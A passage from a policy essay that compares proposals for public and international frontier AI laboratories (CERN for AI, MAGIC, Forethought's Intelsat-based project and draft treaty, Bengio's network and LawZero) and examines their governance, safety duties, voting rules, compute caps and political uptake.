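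The institution would also need a Safety and Security Framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that crossed the threshold for synthetic biology, for instance, might need closer monitoring and better protection against theft. Sensitive projects would stay with in-house teams, often in secure facilities. The institution would publish the weights of its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to qualified companies, and offer the most dangerous only as a service.

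A Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts would help write the framework, share responsibility for following it, and audit whether staff had followed it, so the board would be checking some of its own work. A second expert body, the Mission Alignment Board, would run internal audits and publish parts of them. Only the governments' board could act on a bad audit result, by refusing to approve a significant scaling decision or by replacing the executive director. No outside body would formally oversee the governments' board.

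### Projects that would take over the frontier

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose ending private frontier development. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most or all of the economically valuable work people do. Countries would set up MAGIC by treaty as the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a certain amount of compute. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

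The suggested limit of 10^24 operations was meant for the models of 2023. Training the larger Apertus model took about six times as many, so the Swiss universities would have broken the law if the limit had been in force.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly build more capable models if it succeeded, and otherwise stop building and wait for a breakthrough. No other proposal has such a strict stopping rule. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would judge the proof, and they concede that there is little evidence yet for safer designs. Read literally, the rule could keep MAGIC at its starting level permanently.

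The site would be among the most secure on Earth, with computers cut off from the internet and scientists working in separate groups. Staff who revealed secrets could go to prison. The proposal has no budget.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines a more commercial precedent than a physics laboratory. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Members invested money, received returns and service, and voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system. A private American company managed Intelsat and hired other companies to build the satellites. The US started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions required a further 12.5%, so it needed some European support.

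The 2025 report doesn't argue for a joint AGI project, leaves enforcement to later work and includes no specific safety duties. A follow-up from January 2026, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, tentatively supports one and includes a draft treaty. Nine countries would found the project: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to do the work. Member countries would ban other training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them.

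The draft treaty defines "safe" models as ones that developers have tested extensively for loss of control and that can't help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan. Development would follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets the precautions for each level of ability. If technically possible, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the data centres, though the draft doesn't specify whether one country could use them alone.

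The voting rules would constrain the US less than they appear to. The US would get 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that follow the rules another 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. If only shares already issued count, the US would begin with at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, so the six-founder rule would be the only real check on it.

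That check covers decisions such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing the company that builds it. Starting a much larger training run isn't on the list, so the US could approve one by itself unless the scaling policy says otherwise.

### The four questions

| Proposal | Whom does it bind on safety? | What must that party do? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
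| Bengio's network | The laboratories | Work only on defence; never seek dominance | An umbrella organisation of member countries | Nothing specific |
| MAGIC | The consortium | Stop building if it can't prove a system safe; keep its work secure | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| CERN for AI | The institution's directors | Spend at least 25% on foundational research; follow a safety framework | Two expert boards | The governments' board can replace the executive director |
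| Forethought's 2026 draft treaty | The project and its contractors | Test models; follow a scaling policy; protect the weights | Member governments | Founders can withhold their parts of the weights or use the kill switches |

The penalties in the MAGIC plan apply only to parties other than MAGIC. Member states would make cloud companies block large training runs and would restrict chip exports to countries that broke the ban. The plan has no provision for responding if MAGIC itself skipped a safety proof.

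CERN for AI and the draft treaty come closest to a safety mandate, because someone could act against the project itself. But their most important parts, the framework and the scaling policy, don't exist yet, so nobody knows how dangerous a model would have to be before work stopped.

### Can one project afford to wait?

The central argument for these laboratories is that competition discourages caution. A company two months ahead of its rivals would lose its lead if it spent six months investigating a worrying test result, but a public project with no rivals could take that time. *Taking control* (2023), which includes MAGIC in a wider plan, argues that a worldwide cap on compute would let the consortium do its research without being drawn into a race.

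The argument therefore depends on the cap. CERN for AI has no cap and would start behind the leading companies, so it would have no lead to give up by slowing down. Its governments could still choose to move slowly and accept an outdated model. But Petropoulos and colleagues also want the institution to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one", and a finance minister who has paid several billion euros will probably expect it to do so.

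Bengio's proposed laboratories would have to build faster if companies and universities published faster. Their defensive AI would need to be at least as capable as the systems it defends against, and Bengio expects attackers to use the latest published research.

Forethought's 2026 plan combines a ban with a project that would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that the project could pause at dangerous moments. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a run three times larger would give a lead of about one year over a rival whose compute stayed the same, and a run ten times larger would give about two years. A rival that was also buying chips would catch up sooner.

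The project would be extremely expensive. On the trends Forethought cites, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without it. The project's larger runs would also bring AGI sooner. The author accepts this in exchange for being able to stop and start, which is reasonable only if the project actually stops.

Companies could also stay at or near the frontier without breaking the ban. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than a tenth of the treaty's limit. The project could lower the limit, and Hausenloy and colleagues expected MAGIC to do so as methods improved. Each reduction would bring more laboratories under the ban and make it harder to police.

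Intelsat offers some historical evidence on whether the people running a project without rivals will take their time. The American government turned down a system of medium-altitude satellites that the telephone company AT&T wanted to build, although it was probably the fastest route to an international network. The government preferred satellites in higher orbits that could also serve poor countries cheaply. So a government can accept a slower technology when it has a reason to, which in this case was influence in the developing world. But the same government was also rushing to beat the Soviet Union to a success in space.

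A monopoly would remove the commercial reason to hurry but not the political ones. The case for caution is strongest for MAGIC, where a treaty would stop every rival and a written rule would stop the consortium too. MAGIC would also require the most from governments, and Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address its political feasibility.

### Concentrated power and single points of failure

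Bengio objects to any scheme that restricts advanced AI to a few laboratories, because whoever controls the organisation with the most capable AI has enormous power. This is his main reason for wanting a network of laboratories. He argues that the other member countries would have AI of comparable strength if one stopped being a democracy, and that if one laboratory accidentally created a rogue system, there would be several good systems to counter it.

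The second half of this argument is less convincing. A network makes any one failure less decisive, but it also makes a failure somewhere more likely. If each laboratory had a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, a network of five would have a 9.6% chance of at least one theft. Laboratories that share their methods are also likely to share their mistakes, so a flaw that made one system go rogue might be present in the others.

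Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could slow it down. They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, even though this would weaken security somewhat. They also want all countries to be able to join MAGIC and share its benefits. Membership would not necessarily bring control, however, because they expect only a narrow group to take part in the most advanced research.

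Forethought's proposal would divide control physically, with split weights and kill switches to prevent the US from seizing the project after it has built AGI. But half of the computing would be in the US, and a country with those data centres, most of the votes and the companies' engineers might find a way around an encryption key held in Wellington. The author defends the American majority as necessary to get the US to join, since the alternative is probably an American project with no foreign check.

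A reader's comment on the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* raises the opposite worry, that a project with many members could hardly keep its technology from spreading. CERN for AI would address this by admitting only trusted countries to its most sensitive work. That would help against spies from outside the group, but less against a member that leaves.

### A slow institution, or one more competitor

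International bodies are often slow. Forethought's 2026 note lists bureaucracy as a drawback of a joint project and warns that incompetence could lead to a loss of control over AI. The 2025 report points out that Intelsat took only two years to set up, from an American law in 1962 to an agreement in 1964. It did this by starting with a small group of allies and postponing the hardest questions. The permanent agreements took about two years to negotiate and didn't take effect until 1973, nine years after the first agreement. An AGI project might have to settle its hardest questions much sooner.

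Petropoulos and colleagues propose limiting the governments' board to strategic decisions and using an existing legal form, the EU Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, was operating ten months after officials proposed it, but it has struggled to hire and had only 36 staff after its 2023 recruitment drive.

Delaying a model's release by a few weeks does little harm and may give time to find a fault, but a similar delay in shutting one down could be disastrous. A good rule would therefore require many votes to release a model and only a few to shut it down. Forethought's split weights come close to this, because the model stays locked until six founders agree to open it.

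A public laboratory could also make the race worse by joining it. This applies mainly to CERN for AI, which would push companies to keep ahead of a new, well-funded rival. Petropoulos and colleagues hope that other developers will copy its safety standards, starting a "race to the top". This is doubtful for the same reason as with a public option, because customers can't easily see how carefully a laboratory tests. Bengio would keep his laboratories' discoveries secret to avoid speeding up other developers. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, and the method leaked, a company could use it to make the largest models far more powerful.

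### What governments have taken up

CERN for AI has had the most political support. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for such an institution, and Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* said that members of her new team were responsible for creating it. In February 2025 she announced InvestAI, a €200 billion programme of public and private investment with €20 billion for AI gigafactories. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reported that Max Reddel of CFG found the sum "very promising". Kimmo Koski, the head of Finland's national computing centre, wanted more thought about what the extra computing would achieve.

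In *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, CFG later presented the gigafactories as following its calls for action. The adopted programme kept the computers but dropped the safety duties. The gigafactory tender reserves no share for foundational research, requires no framework of danger thresholds, and gives no public board a say over how far a developer may scale a model. A gigafactory rents out machines, whereas CERN for AI would have trained the models itself and could have held its own staff to those duties.

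Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a European network of AI laboratories, also think the EU's initiatives fall short of a real CERN for AI. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* describes their alternative, a publicly governed centre founded by treaty. The Centre for Future Generations has suggested that RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science, could become the research half of its own plan if officials designed the programme properly.

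No government is known to have adopted MAGIC or the Intelsat model. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission came closest in September 2026, when they called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their proposals would regulate existing laboratories without creating a public one.

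Bengio's idea has come closest to reality, on a small scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. It is trying to build an honest AI that can act as a guardrail for other systems. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Yoon (2026) reported in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* that Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership on Canadian computing, according to Soltys's (2026) *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

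LawZero matches part of the 2023 design, since it is a non-profit with a safety mission and now has public money from two democracies. But it is one laboratory, without the umbrella organisation that was supposed to set standards and stop any government from steering the work. It is also much smaller than CERN for AI, which would cost at least 150 times as much.

A founding mission can outlast a minister's priorities because staff join for it and donors expect it. But unless someone can enforce it, it works like a purpose clause, and no known condition requires LawZero to pass a particular test before it builds a stronger system. Canada and Germany have promised "up to" C$300 million, so they may be able to make later payments conditional on such a test.
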